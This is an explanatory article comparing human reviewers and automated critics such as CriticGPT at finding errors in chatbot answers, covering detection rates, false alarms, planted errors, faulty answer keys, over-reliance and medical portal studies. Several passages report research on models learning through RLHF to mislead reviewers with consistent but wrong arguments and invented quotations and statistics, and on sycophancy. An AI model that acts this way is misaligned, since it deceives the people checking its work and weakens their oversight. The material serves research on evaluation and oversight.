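# Human Review and Automated Critique of AI Chatbot Answers: Which Finds More Errors?

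## What does checking a chatbot's answer involve, and how is it measured?

A chatbot is a conversational program built on a large language model, a system that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its answers tend to be fluent whether or not they are right. They may contain false facts, code that fails on unusual inputs, or a plausible argument with one bad step, so they need checking. A *reviewer* is any person who checks them, whether the user who asked, a rater whom the developer pays, or a professional such as a doctor or programmer. Increasingly, the checker is another model, or the same model rechecking its own answer. Which of these finds more errors depends a good deal on the checker's task and on how the experimenter scores the results.

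### The jobs and the checkers

The simplest task is to judge the answer as a whole. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave reviewers three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was right, and ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct. It is harder to mark where an answer goes wrong and explain why. A reviewer who corrects a draft must also make sure the correction is right. Sometimes the reviewer has to summarise an answer for someone else, as when a nurse tells a patient what a chatbot wrote about a drug. The summary can repeat an error or omit a warning that the answer contained.

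A checker can correctly judge an answer to be flawed without finding the error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) scored these two abilities separately in *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of worked solutions with expert notes on their mistakes. On graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o did about as well as some stronger models at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the flaw. One of their hardest tests asked what was wrong with arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model answered 40% of these correctly, and the human experts 26%.

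A reviewer's score also depends on whether the experimenter counts answers or sentences. Some parts of *FindTheFlaws* have a label for every sentence, while others have one label per solution. A reviewer who spots one of three faulty sentences in an answer gets full credit if the experimenter counts answers, but one-third credit if the experimenter counts sentences.

A person can check an answer alone, using whatever reference works and tools are available. A *critic* is a model that reads a question and an answer and describes what is wrong with the answer. CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built at OpenAI and described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, attaches comments to quoted passages. *Self-evaluation* is a model's assessment of its own answer, in the form of a critique, a verdict or a confidence score. Using a critic can resemble self-evaluation. McAleese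 and colleagues started CriticGPT and the ChatGPT versions in their experiments from the same checkpoint, a saved state of one trained network, so the critic and the model that wrote the answer could plausibly miss the same errors.

People and models can also work together. In the CriticGPT experiments, assisted reviewers received a form already containing the critic's comments, which they could keep, delete or reword, and they could add their own. In *confidence-based routing*, the AI's verdict stands where its confidence is high, and people check the rest.

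Checking also matters for training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings of answers, then adjust the chatbot until it scores well with the reward model. Errors that raters miss can therefore be rewarded. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that such training makes an unwanted behavior more common exactly when the behavior goes together with high reward in the model's earlier answers.

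### Detection rate, false alarms and precision

Three quantities do most of the work:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\text{errors present}}$$

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{sound answers flagged}}{\text{all sound answers}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{real problems reported}}{\text{all problems reported}}$$

The detection rate is also called *recall*. A *false alarm* is a reported problem that doesn't exist, and one that a critic invents is a *hallucinated problem*. Critics also produce nitpicks, which are true but trivial, and experimenters have to decide how to classify them. McAleese and colleagues counted nitpicks together with hallucinated problems.

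Terms vary between papers, and one can mislead. Wen and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of wrong answers that reviewers approved, which is one minus the detection rate. It does not measure false alarms in the sense above. In one of their question-answering experiments, this rate rose from 41.0% before RLHF to 65.1% after it, so the reviewers' detection rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. The model's answers became hardly more correct over the same training.

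A reviewer can find more errors than another but have lower precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them contain an error. A person who reads all of them finds 50% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 sound answers. That makes 50 errors caught and 45 false alarms, for a precision of 50/95, or 53%. An automated critic finds 80% of the errors but wrongly flags 20% of the sound answers. It catches 80 errors and raises 180 false alarms, for a precision of 80/260, or 31%.

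Suppose the person and the critic each check everything separately, and we pool their flags. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that both miss is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so together they catch 90 of the 100 errors, ten more than the critic alone. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because an error that is subtle for one checker is often subtle for the other. If the 20 errors that the critic misses are all among the 50 that the person misses, pooling catches only 80, and the person adds only false alarms.

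The person has less to read if they see only the 260 answers that the critic flagged. They can then catch at most 80 errors, however carefully they read, because the other 20 are in answers the critic did not flag. If they recognise errors at the usual 50% rate, they will catch 40.

| Way of checking (invented figures) | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | undefined | 90.0% |
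| Person alone | 50 | 45 | 53% | 90.5% |
| Critic alone | 80 | 180 | 31% | 80.0% |
| Both check everything, flags pooled | 90 | 216 | 29% | 77.4% |
| Person checks only the critic's flags | 40 | 9 | 82% | 93.1% |

The last two rows assume that person and critic err independently, on sound answers as well as flawed ones.

The right-hand column shows why accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an unreliable measure. When most of the answers are sound, accuracy mostly reflects how the checker treats those answers. Approving every answer scores 90%, almost as much as the person who catches half the errors. The arrangement with the highest accuracy catches fewer errors than either checker alone.

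Other single-number scores have the same weakness. Recchia and colleagues report verdicts as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with *sound* solutions as the target. The person in the example and the checker who approves everything then both score exactly 18/19, or about 0.947.

Precision has a different problem because it depends on how common errors are. If 500 of the 1,000 answers were flawed and the two checkers flagged flawed and correct answers at the same rates as before, the person's precision would be 91% and the critic's 80%. Test sets often contain this large a share of flawed answers. The medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, for example, come with 160 flawed solutions and 62 correct ones. Precision measured on such a set will greatly overstate precision in everyday use, where errors may be rare.

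*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of questions with an answer key), gives a real example of low precision. The audit flagged a question whenever at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. A model with access to authoritative sources then checked the flags and confirmed 238 wrong keys, or 23.8% of the flags it checked. In 653 cases, the key was right and the models had agreed on a wrong answer. The flags are quite useful for narrowing down where to look, but they would make a terrible list of errors.

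### Planted and natural errors

To compute a detection rate, experimenters need to know how many errors there were to find, so they usually plant them. A *planted error* is one that experimenters put into an answer, so they know where it is, and a *natural error* is one that the model made by itself. McAleese and colleagues give two more reasons for planting errors: many unaltered answers contain no severe error, and raters agree more about the quality of a critique when they have a description of the bug. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of faulty programs with extra bugs inserted by models, concedes that natural model errors would be more realistic but treats collecting them at scale as infeasible.

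There are at least two reasons to expect different results from the two kinds. One is selection. People who plant errors can make them as subtle as they like, and in the CriticGPT project they had instructions to plant bugs that a critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Sets of natural errors lean the other way, because an error gets into the set only after somebody has noticed it. The errors that everyone overlooks are missing from the count, which flatters every checker. (The natural bugs in the CriticGPT study were accordingly easier for people to spot than the planted ones.)

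Invented errors also differ in kind from real ones, though the evidence comes from a neighbouring field. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared mistakes made up by models with mistakes from real students. Annotators took 84% of the made-up mistakes for human work. But most were clean bugs with a single cause, and about two thirds were faulty conditions or boundary errors, whereas 28% of the real submissions fitted no named category. A checker who is good at textbook mistakes would do better on the made-up set than on the real one. It is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that invented and real chatbot errors differ in the same way.

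Wen and colleagues found a related gap when they tested an automated detector called a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version was nearly perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On the wrong answers that ordinary RLHF had produced, the probe did little better than guessing. So a high detection rate on planted errors is decent evidence that a checker can find planted errors, but weaker evidence that it can find others.

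### When the answer key is wrong

With natural errors, someone has to decide what counts as an error. Experimenters score a checker against a verdict they treat as correct, called the *reference label*, which can itself be wrong. When it is, a critic that rightly objects to an answer is scored as raising a false alarm, and a reviewer who rightly approves one is scored as missing an error. In the invented example, suppose that 20 of the 900 "sound" answers really contain errors and that the critic catches 16 of them. Its true precision is then 37%, not the official 31%.

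The real distortions can be much larger. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review cases from six physics benchmarks and sort 308 apparent model errors by cause. The question or reference solution was defective in 194 cases, the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model had made a mistake in only 19. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same number. For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so these proportions apply to suspicious cases, not to all labels. But these are the cases where a strong checker disagrees with the answer key. As models make fewer real errors, faulty labels account for a larger share of the apparent ones.

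Tests written by experts can also contain wrong questions and reference answers. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, re-examined the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test that specialists wrote. They confirmed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 undecided. Where the question or the reference answer had been wrong, models' average accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the repair. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, points out that wrong labels also spread because developers of new benchmarks copy old labels without rechecking them.

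### Reliance and complementarity

Studies can also measure how seeing an AI's output affects a person's judgment. *Over-reliance* means following an AI's output when it is wrong and the person would have done better without it, as when a reviewer withdraws a correct objection because an AI critic found nothing. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring output that is right, as when a reviewer deletes a critic's true comment as a nitpick. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is a behavior, while trust is a feeling. For example, someone in a hurry may follow a system without trusting it much.

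Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two common ways of measuring over-reliance on AI advice, each used in ten of them. The loose method counts everyone whose final decision is wrong after wrong advice, including people who had made the same mistake before they saw the advice. The strict method records a person's judgment before showing the advice, and counts over-reliance only if the person was right at first and then switched. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the strict method and notes that it cannot measure reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start.

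The strict count fits the definition better, since it shows what the person would have done alone. But it is harder to apply to chatbots, because users often read the answer before forming a view. There is then no first judgment to record, so the experimenter needs a comparison group without the AI. Answers can also be partly right, which makes it unclear whether accepting one is a mistake.

People and AI achieve *complementarity* when they do better together than either does alone. If a critic raises the share of errors a person finds from 50% to 70%, but finds 80% by itself, it has helped the person without achieving complementarity. Whether a pairing achieves complementarity also depends on the measure. In the invented example, pooling the flags gives higher detection but lower precision than either checker alone, while sending only the critic's flags to the person gives higher precision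 but lower detection.

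## How many errors do people find when they check alone?

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer messages that patients send through online portals. A model drafts the reply, and a doctor or nurse edits and sends it. Often nobody else checks the draft before the patient reads it, so portal messages are a good place to measure how many errors a person finds without an automated critic.

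### Detection rates

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) describes a simulated exercise in which 20 practising primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. One had a typo in a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

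PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the experiment, reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, a physician caught the error in about one third of the faulty drafts. Only five physicians caught the ketoacidosis. Medical Economics adds that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. That is seven to nine of the 20, so for each error at least four physicians edited the draft but left the error in.

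Of the 20 physicians, 19 sent at least one faulty reply and only one corrected all four drafts. This count is a rough measure of how many errors reviewers catch, because even a reviewer who catches 80% of errors has a 59% chance of missing at least one out of four (1 − 0.8⁴). For a reviewer who catches a third of errors, the chance is almost 99%.

The one-third figure is rough because it comes from four errors and 20 people, and four different errors might have given quite a different figure. Biro and colleagues also counted what the physicians sent, not what they noticed, so someone may have seen the typo and left it because the patient would understand. No comparison group wrote replies from scratch. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a misleading draft, so the experiment measures detection but doesn't measure how much of the failure was over-reliance. Among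 the physicians, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

People did better on computer programs, at least in one condition. Wen and colleagues recruited ten students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. Within their ten minutes, the students could run each program on test inputs of their own. The three-minute reading task went to 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Both groups judged the same model before and after RLHF. Turning the published shares of wrong answers approved into detection rates gives:

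| Task, and the reward used in training | Wrong answers caught before RLHF | Wrong answers caught after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on people's verdicts on such answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Each reading question had only two possible answers, so a reviewer guessing at random would catch about half of the wrong ones. The freelancers caught a few percentage points more than half before RLHF and much less than half afterwards. These rates may slightly overstate how many errors the freelancers caught, because Wen and colleagues counted a reviewer who was exactly 50% confident as rejecting the answer.

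Wen and colleagues presented the drop as an unintended result of standard RLHF, but that claim is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code, which they describe in their 2026 ICLR reply, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training on the reading task, the software cut each story off after about 480 tokens (word fragments), although the stories averaged about 5,000, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. Under these conditions, a model can get more reward for answers that sound right than for answers that are right.

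Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three training experiments, the reading task with the general reward model, after removing the bugs and switching to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Correctness rose along with the reward. Restoring the truncation lowered correctness but did not bring back the original pattern, in which reward rose while correctness fell. So the bugs may not be the whole explanation, and the choice of model or the added reasoning may matter too. The original researchers replied that truncation is common in training software and that they withheld the story on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text.

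The reply by Chandna and colleagues does not undermine the human measurements, because how the models became persuasive doesn't change what the reviewers did. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study with human reviewers, and they did not retrain the programming model. People with three to ten minutes per item approved between 30% and 70% of the wrong answers, and they approved more of them when the answers came from the models trained to score highly on a reward model. However, the study no longer provides good evidence that ordinary RLHF makes answers harder to check, or an estimate of how much harder. Chandna and colleagues do accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

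### Do two people find the same errors?

These reviewers were easy to score because each answer was either right or wrong. Scoring is harder when reviewers must mark the faulty words in a text. There may be no agreed list of errors, so researchers often ask two people to mark the same text and measure how much their marks overlap.

For *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowd workers, all native English speakers, to check 496 hotel highlights, which are short advertising lines that a model writes from a hotel's description. Two workers compared each highlight with the description and marked anything that contradicted it, took it out of context, or could not be checked against it.

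The agreement score treats one person's marks as the reference and the other's as the reports. Precision is the share of the second person's marks that match the first's, and recall is the share of the first person's marks that the second also made. The F1 score combines the two as before. If each person marks ten passages of equal length and three are the same, the F1 score is 0.3. Two marks match under the loose rule if they overlap, and under the strict rule only if they also name the same type of error.

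| Whose marks are compared | Longer descriptions, strict | Longer, loose | Shorter descriptions, strict | Shorter, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.19–0.20 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| A person and GPT-4o | 0.08–0.09 | 0.19–0.26 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.27–0.29 |

Two people agreed on roughly a third of their marks at best, and on much less if they also had to agree on what was wrong. On the longer descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with a person much less than two people agreed with each other. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that no model reached the human level, but on the shorter descriptions GPT-4o agreed with a person about as well as another person did. This was partly because it marked far more passages in that group, 298 against 144 and 161 in the two sets of human marks. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very little, but mostly accurately. Both models are old, so their scores are weak evidence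 about current ones.

The human scores are hard to interpret because many of the workers did poor work. Only 24% passed the attention checks, one of which was a highlight that described views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. The company's own experts examined 60 of the marks and found no error in 32 of them. Treating the agreement scores as detection rates would therefore be a mistake.

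Low agreement between reviewers could mean that they miss most errors, or that they find most of them but also mark about as many things that aren't errors. If two reviewers each find any given error with probability *d*, independently, and never raise a false alarm, their F1 score equals *d*. A score of 0.3 would then mean that each finds 30% of the errors. If only a share *p* of each reviewer's marks are real errors, and their false alarms never coincide, the score falls to *p* × *d*. With *p* at 28/60, as in the experts' sample, a score of 0.3 would correspond to a detection rate of about 64%. Both sets of assumptions are too simple, since reviewers tend to find the same easy errors and wrongly mark the same confusing sentences.

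If two paid readers disagree this much about natural errors, a critic's measured precision will depend heavily on whose labels are used as the reference. Schmidtová and colleagues spent almost £800 on the annotations and concluded that crowd workers are unsuited to tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgments.

### Why errors get past people

The obvious explanation is that people don't know enough about the subject. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 11% of those who described their habits said they check when a result looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts what they already know. That only works for people who know something about the subject. A layperson who reads that nausea will pass with a change of diet has no reason to suspect a mistake.

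The physicians had the relevant training, but most of them still did not notice that a draft had missed ketoacidosis. Two of the four errors in that experiment were failures to recognise an emergency. To catch them, a reader had to think of the diagnosis independently while a plausible alternative was already on the screen. That difficulty cannot explain every missed error, because at least 13 physicians also missed the typo in the drug's name, which was visible in the text. Biro and colleagues suggested that workload, fatigue and the fact that 14 of the 18 drafts were sound may have lowered the physicians' vigilance, but their experiment did not test these causes separately.

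Time pressure plausibly explains much of the poor performance on the reading task. A passage of 5,000 tokens is several thousand words, which few people can read in three minutes, and the freelancers used all three. Panels of three to five people with no time limit produced the reference labels for the same questions, so people can evidently answer them when they have time to read. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so nobody knows how quickly detection would have improved with more time. In the programming task, the students' verdicts were worse for programs written after RLHF, even though they spent slightly longer on those programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

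The students did worse partly because the faulty programs written after RLHF had fewer of the errors they tended to look for first. These were lines that would fail on extreme inputs, such as reading past the end of a list. The programs were also more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on running their own tests. A pilot study had shown that reviewers write only two or three simple tests. In one example, a program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests. An earlier program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full tests, but its error was easy to spot because the code was tidy.

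Errors in prose also became harder to notice after RLHF. Before it, a model arguing for a wrong answer would sometimes start by defending one option and end by defending the other, and reviewers noticed. After it, the arguments were consistent. One answer about academic publishing contained invented quotations full of economic figures, and the reviewer accepted it because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". To check the figures, the reviewer would have had to search the passage under a time limit.

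In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) observed the same habit without a reward model. Over three rounds, evaluators judged several chatbots' answers to increasingly dense tasks. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well formed. They also failed to keep criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency separate. The study is qualitative, so it supports fluent prose as a cause of missed errors but doesn't measure how many are missed.

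The hotel study suggests that slow lookups can also lead people to mark correct passages as errors. These mistakes were more common with the longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as an error, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. When looking something up takes too long, then, some reviewers approve and others object, in both cases without checking the facts.

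### What checking costs

Reviewers who find an error must also fix it, and if a draft needs enough fixing, it would be quicker to write the answer themselves. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing drafted replies to patients would need. They started from 146,000 exchanges in a hospital's portal, all answered by clinicians, and had models draft replies to a small set of real and partly synthetic messages. A judge model then compared each draft with a clinician's own reply, sentence by sentence, to identify what a clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply.

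The best drafts came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt explaining what clinicians' replies usually contain. They scored 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. That sounds like a modest saving, but the comparison is with deleting the whole draft and then writing the whole reply. A busy clinician would rather compare the draft with a blank page. Let *r* be the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and *p* the share of the draft worth keeping. Then, roughly,

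$$\frac{\text{additions} + \text{deletions}}{\text{length of the clinician's reply}} = (1 - r) + \left(\frac{r}{p} - r\right)$$

For the Gemini drafts, *r* was 0.43 and *p* was 0.20. The clinician would have to write 57% of the reply and delete text about 1.7 times as long as the reply, so the edits would total 2.3 times the reply's length. Such a draft may still save time because deleting is much quicker than writing, but the clinician has to read all of it before deleting most of it.

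Not all of this editing is correction. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24, slightly below the best models. Presumably few of those replies were wrong, so most of the estimated editing is rewording to fit the clinician's own language and habits. A reviewer who only wants to remove errors would need to edit much less, but a reviewer in a hurry may cut back on correcting errors as well as on rewording.

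Some of the differences matter medically. About 36% of the clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, compared with 2% of the drafts from models without special prompts or training. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 34% of replies. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux reported constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require some adjustment in diet, and a physician replaced this by asking whether she might be pregnant.

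That example comes from Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which also states that physicians may spend more time editing than writing. This remains a conjecture because the researchers did not time anyone. In the same release, however, Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, reports that physicians he works with say drafts save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that clinicians would have to edit less than 30% of a draft before the benefit became substantial.

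Records from real use suggest that clinicians often ignore AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzes system logs from a large New York health system, covering 75 health professionals between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff unnecessary text to look at. Replies still went out 6.76% faster with the drafts, although staff took slightly more steps in the inbox. The logs show how long messages waited, but not whether the replies contained more errors.

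### How often do users check at all?

Ordinary users, unlike physicians and paid reviewers, don't have to look at every item, and estimates of how often they check vary widely. Kelley and colleagues, at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. Only 13% said "always". Some respondents said they didn't check because the task was unimportant, because the tool had been reliable so far, or because checking defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

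Other surveys suggest that people check less often. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one by the consultancy EY, in which fewer than one in three users verify AI-generated content, and another by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees trust the output without checking. However, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports that 68.0% of participants always verify factual content and 51.6% always verify numbers. Differences in wording probably explain much of this variation. The last survey asked participants which kinds of output they *always* verify, which rather implies that they have such a habit, whereas almost anyone can easily claim to verify output "at least sometimes".

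"Checking" an answer can also involve little verification. Only a quarter of Kelley and colleagues' respondents mentioned comparing the output with another source. Others described reading it through for tone or grammar, which would catch few false facts. Clicking through to a chatbot's sources seems to be uncommon. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports Reuters Institute survey data from 27 markets, where 4% of respondents said they always or often click from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. Part of the gap arises because the 4% is a share of all respondents, many of whom don't get news from chatbots. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), a comment piece about a study for a publishers' association, reports that one in four British ChatGPT users say they click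 through to links.

The share of errors a user finds depends as much on what share of answers they check as on how well they check them. Someone who checks a third of all answers, and finds a third of the errors in those, finds one error in nine. People can improve on this by choosing well what to check. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said that a high-stakes subject prompts them to double-check, which is sensible because it directs checking to where an error would do harm. Suspicion is a less reliable guide to where the errors are because, as Kelley and colleagues point out, it fails when an answer contains only errors that are hard to see.

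People may be even less suspicious of answers that look polished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its model Claude from one week in January 2026. The share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower when Claude had produced a document, a program or another finished item than when it had not. The researchers could see only what users typed, so they would have counted someone who ran the code or asked a colleague as not checking. Users may also care less about facts when the product is, say, an app design.

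The best evidence on behavior comes from *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), which gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others never checked. Whether they checked depended mainly on the person, for instance on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the particular answer. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm manner. Consulting another AI was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web search was not. Participants chose whether and where to look, so this difference may reflect who used each source as much as how useful the source was.

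## Do automated critics find more errors than paid human reviewers?

In 2024, OpenAI's critics caught substantially more planted bugs in short programs than programmers the company paid to review code, but the critics also reported many more problems that weren't real. Later tests use much stronger models and harder code, but most don't have people do the same task, so they provide a lot of evidence about the critics' performance but little about how people would have compared.

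### Critiques of summaries

OpenAI first tried critics on summaries. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, collected human-written critiques of short summaries that each covered one aspect of a story or article, and trained language models to imitate the critiques. They then asked paid raters to list everything wrong with a summary. Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could copy any of them into their own list with one click.

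Raters who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. Raters working alone objected to 54% of the summaries the model had written, while raters with critiques objected to 78%. But someone who sees eight objections may accept some bad ones, so Saunders and colleagues also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and judge the raters' objections to them. Raters found this flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The share of objections that the writers considered valid barely changed, at 73% without critiques and 71% with them. Because raters with critiques made more objections, they also made more invalid ones, which works out to about 0.39 per summary, compared with 0.23 for raters working alone.

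A detection rate of 27% is low for people with no time limit on a short task. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that the task takes only about ten minutes. Raters were told to read only as much of the source text as they needed, which may partly explain the low rate. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long, so some raters may never have reached the passage that exposed the flaw, whereas the model processed the whole text every time.

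Even so, raters found the model's critiques substantially less helpful than those written by people. Larger models did better, but they could still identify more flawed answers than they could explain. The 2022 critics offered a cheap supply of extra objections, many of them minor, for a person to accept or ignore.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

A model that imitates human critiques can't easily become better than the people it imitates. McAleese and colleagues instead trained CriticGPT with RLHF, using people's ratings of critiques.

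A contractor usually began by adding a bug to a Python program that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a function was supposed to return *n* separate empty lists, and the contractor changed it to return the same list *n* times. The result looks correct when printed, but adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. The contractor then described the bug as though they had caught it in a code review.

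Next, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered program. Three came from models, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem. They also scored its overall quality. OpenAI trained a reward model on the overall rankings, then used it to train the critic. Critics trained without planted bugs, only on comparisons of unaltered programs, did far worse.

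This training made the critic cautious. More of its comments were correct than those of ordinary ChatGPT, but on natural bugs it could miss more. McAleese and colleagues compensated with a search that runs each time the critic writes. The search software forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage from the answer, so that it has to comment on something, and samples four versions. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces another quotation onto each, and samples four continuations of both. After four rounds, there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The software picks the one with the highest value of

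$$\text{reward} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

where the reward is the reward model's score and λ is a bonus for each passage that the critique comments on. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward of 1.0 and one with five comments has a reward of 0.4. With λ = 0.1, they score 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique wins. With λ = 0.3, they score 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one wins. Roughly speaking, an extra comment survives if it lowers the reward by less than λ.

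Raising λ therefore gives more complete critiques, but also more invented problems and nitpicks. OpenAI can change λ without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, which gave averages of two, three, four and five comments, and used the one that averaged four for their main results. They don't know which value would be best for training a chatbot, because finding out would have meant collecting separate ratings and training a separate chatbot for each value, which was too expensive.

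### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

The human reviewers were contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing which ones a person had written.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones in more than 80% of comparisons on planted bugs and 63% on natural bugs. The lead was probably smaller on natural bugs partly because people found these easier. CriticGPT had also learned to leave out several types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. These preferences don't measure detection alone, because raters also considered whether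 a critique was accurate and concise.

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to see why the contractors did worse. They attributed this mainly to the contractors making fewer comments, and to a lesser extent to gaps in their knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example) and the difficulty of some of the bugs.

Critiques that make more claims are generally more likely to catch any given bug, which complicates the comparison. A contractor who made two comments might have caught more bugs by listing ten suspicions, but with more false alarms. The contractors invented far fewer problems than either model and made fewer nitpicks. Because they commented more sparingly than the models, the experiment doesn't establish whether contractors or models would find more errors at the same false-alarm rate.

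In one published critique, CriticGPT reviewed a function ChatGPT had written that was meant to open files only inside the folder "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT correctly objected that a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2", would also pass the check. But it also complained that the function opened files only for reading, although the task didn't mention writing.

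In the human–critic teams, contractors often deleted some of CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were much more complete than those of people working alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They also contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, roughly as one would expect from people who mostly delete comments. But the contractors weeded out bad comments better than the search did, since at a similar level of completeness the teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT did at any value of λ. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people in 60% of comparisons, which is too close to CriticGPT's 63% to call a difference.

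McAleese and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. They are certain that some people could outperform the models, since the contractors were typical of OpenAI's raters and not the best programmers available. The programs were short, and the planted bugs differed from ordinary model errors. The experiments also didn't cover bugs spread over many parts of a program.

Critiques from an early predecessor of CriticGPT, written without the search, did not significantly help contractors on one harder test. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competitive programming problem was correct, without running any code. To get pairs that people found difficult, the researchers had to sample many solutions from ChatGPT, but they sampled only one critique per solution. They suspect that the critic couldn't spot the bugs because of this imbalance in computing power.

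### Answers that a rater had called flawless

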